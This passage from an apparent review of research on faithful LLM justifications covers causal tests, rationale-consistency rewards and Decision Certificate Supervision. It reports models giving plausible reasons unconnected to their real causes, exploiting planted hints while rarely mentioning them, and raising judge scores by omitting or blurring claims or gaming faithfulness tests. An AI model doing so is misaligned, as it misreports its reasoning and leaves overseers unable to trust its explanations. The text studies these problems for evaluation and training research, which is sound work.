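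*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) sets a stricter standard. Researchers plant a cue that is known to drive the answer and ask the model why it chose that answer. They replace the model's internal representation of the cue with that of a different cue. The explanation draws on the real cause only if it shifts towards the new cue, and shifts more than it does after a similar change that carries no information about cues. Otherwise the model may be giving a plausible account of its answer without access to its real cause. This test requires access to the model's internals, which most people who grade justifications don't have.

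Narrators are also central to Wang's argument that LLMs should not yet get credit for explaining people's decisions. For example, a model might predict which gambles people choose and attribute the choices to loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains, but a narrator who saw the choices could write the same explanation. Wang therefore wants researchers to say exactly what the explanation should identify and to rule out narrators. Wang also wants them to run a test that suits the claim, such as changing the point from which people count gains and losses, and to limit their conclusions to the people and tasks they tested.

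The same standard makes sense for a model's account of its own decisions. In one respect it is easier to meet for a model than for a person, because a tester can rerun the model on edited evidence as often as necessary, whereas a person would remember the first version.

A justification can still be useful whatever its origin. A reviewer who opens P2, sees 12 weeks and applies the rule has a good reason to exclude the trial, even if the model found P2 only after deciding. Wang accepts that a rationale can help people understand or contest a decision, and objects only to treating that usefulness as evidence of what caused the decision. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take a similar position on the reasoning that models write before answering. They want developers to keep using it for communication and monitoring, but not to treat it as a sufficient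 account of the model without further checks.

Another reply is that people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable too. Wang answers that this is why psychologists test such accounts before relying on them.

A checkable justification is enough for a reviewer who will verify the decision, but not for the rejected loan applicant described earlier, who needs to know what to change, or for someone deciding whether to leave the next thousand trials to the model. If the model excluded this trial because of how its abstract was written, it may wrongly exclude a longer trial with a similar abstract, and no one could predict that error from this justification.

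### Rewarding reasons that match people's

Some researchers now use scores for justifications to train reward models, which judge other models' answers during training. A reward model typically compares two answers and picks the better one. Generative reward models also write reasons for their choice.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced *rationale consistency*, which compares a reward model's reasons with experts' reasons. GPT-5 split the experts' written reasons into separate points, and the researchers kept only comparisons with three to seven points. The reward model lists five reasons, and an LLM matches them to the experts' points. Each reason can match only one point. The score is the average share of the experts' points that the reward model's reasons match.

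In one comparison, a user wanted adverts of up to 100 characters for a game called Tips. The experts preferred answer B. They noted that answer A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, and that B left out the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B, but o3 found three of these four points, while o3-mini found none and praised B's formatting. Across the whole test, the two models chose the right answer about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. The best of 19 models scored only about 0.4 on that measure.

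Wang and colleagues describe right choices with the wrong reasons as "deceptive alignment", a term that usually means a model is pretending to share its trainers' goals. Their measure can't show whether a model is pretending. It compares a model's stated reasons with people's, so a valid point that the experts missed earns no credit, and the score doesn't show whether o3-mini noticed the character limit without mentioning it. A model could also score well by giving the reasons experts usually give, even if it didn't use them to decide.

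The training reward was a score for matching reasons, multiplied by 1 if the choice was right and 0 if it was wrong. Both parts were needed. When the model was rewarded only for its reasons, it made choices that contradicted them. Rewarding only right choices lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21 and cut the share of reasons that cited specific evidence from 94% to 45%, with vague reasons such as "Response B is more detailed" replacing them.

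The combined reward raised rationale consistency to 0.37. Some increase was likely, because the reward measured much the same thing on the same kind of data. On creative writing, where different people had supplied the reasons, the score rose only from 0.24 to 0.25. The reward model also chose the right answer more often on independent tests, which is better evidence that the combined reward helped. A language model trained with this reward model scored 69% on a creative-writing benchmark, against 62% for one trained with the choice-only version.

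### Decision Certificate Supervision

Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, score reasons without comparing them to human ones. Their method, Decision Certificate Supervision, treats a reward model's reasons as a certificate for its choice and grades three properties from 0 to 1:

- *Soundness* is whether the evidence supports the claims and each conclusion follows from earlier ones. A conclusion scores no higher than its weakest premise.
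- *Coverage* is how many of the important issues the reasons address. A separate LLM lists up to six issues without seeing the reasons.
- *Decision support* is whether the verified claims are enough to justify the choice. Criteria that the reasons don't address count as possible evidence against it.

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three property scores, so a zero on any property gives zero overall. In one example, the question was how long light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A was 6.62 hours, which is right, and answer B was about 5 minutes. Two sets of reasons favoured A. One identified B's conversion error and scored 0.944 for soundness and 1 for the other two properties, or 0.98 overall. The other called B's 5 minutes "factually correct" and scored 0.232, 0.5 and 1 on the same properties, or 0.49 overall.

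Sun and colleagues collected eight judgements for each comparison. If some chose the right answer and others didn't, training favoured the best right judgement over the worst wrong one. If all eight were right, training favoured the one with the best reasons over the one with the worst, provided the gap was large enough. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs were of this second kind. The model would have learned nothing from them if training had rewarded only right choices.

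The table compares both methods with training on correct choices alone. RM-Bench and JudgeBench measure how often a model picks the better of two answers. The JudgeBench figures for Decision Certificate Supervision count a choice only if it is correct with the two answers shown in either order, so they aren't comparable with the others.

| Method and model | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency, Qwen3-14B | 83.6% → 86.7% | 70.0% → 79.1% |
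| Rationale consistency, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 84.9% → 87.1% | 75.7% → 82.0% |
| Decision certificates, Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% → 67.0% | 39.1% → 42.6% |
| Decision certificates, Qwen3-8B | 73.5% → 76.2% | 48.3% → 52.0% |

Sun and colleagues also edited one answer in each of 1,000 comparisons to change an important issue. After training, Llama's reasons reflected the change 89% of the time, up from 65%, and Qwen's did so 93% of the time, up from 87%. This is good evidence that the reasons follow the text. But a model that produced its reasons separately from its choice would also update them if it read the edited answer carefully. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't establish how the model reaches its choice.

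Their score is weakest at detecting omissions. When they deliberately damaged good reasons, the score dropped noticeably for 90% of those with invented evidence and 92% of those with a reversed choice, but for only 67% of those with key issues removed. The list of issues may be part of the problem, because in a separate check the LLM that writes it found only about 29% of the issues that people had marked. Reasons can therefore get a full coverage score while ignoring much of what people consider important.

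### When training improves the score and not the justification

Training makes a model more likely to write whatever the judge rewards, including text that the judge approves by mistake. Suppose a judge passes 25% of unsupported justifications, and a model writes eight of them for the same wrong decision. If the judge's mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.75⁸, or about 90%. Rewarding the ones that pass teaches the model to write more like them. They may just be the most plausible of the eight, since plausible text can mislead judges, as described earlier.

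A model can also raise its score by claiming less. If it drops the false claim of "no extension" from its original justification, its score rises from two claims out of three to two out of two. The exclusion is still wrong under the original rule, and the reader no longer sees the one statement that would have exposed the error. Vague claims also raise the score, because P2 would support "follow-up was limited" for almost any trial.

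Rewarding only correct answers avoids these incentives but doesn't make justifications more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan tested three search agents trained this way from Qwen2.5-7B, and none was less prone to follow planted words than the original model. Their samples were large enough to detect a change of about seven percentage points. Young reports a similar result from the Anthropic study. Training led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

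Several checks can show whether a higher score reflects better justifications, as long as training uses none of them:

- Have people grade justifications from before and after training, without knowing which are which. If the judge's average rises from 0.70 to 0.90 and theirs rises from 0.68 to 0.71, most of the gain is in the judge's approval.
- Pair each justification with passages from a different case. The score should collapse. If it doesn't, the judge is responding to the writing.
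- Count the claims in each justification and check them against the whole file, to see whether the model now says less or leaves out contrary evidence.
- Measure how often the decisions are right on new cases.
- Repeat the tests with edited evidence and planted cues, using new kinds of edit and cue.

The tests could also be used as rewards in training. Khan and Bhuyan suggest penalising a model when its citations follow planted words. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, suggests rewarding a model when its behaviour on edited inputs matches its stated reasons. Either might help, but the model could also learn to pass the test without becoming more faithful. For example, Khan and Bhuyan always planted the words at the end of a passage, so a model could avoid the penalty by never citing a passage for its last few words.
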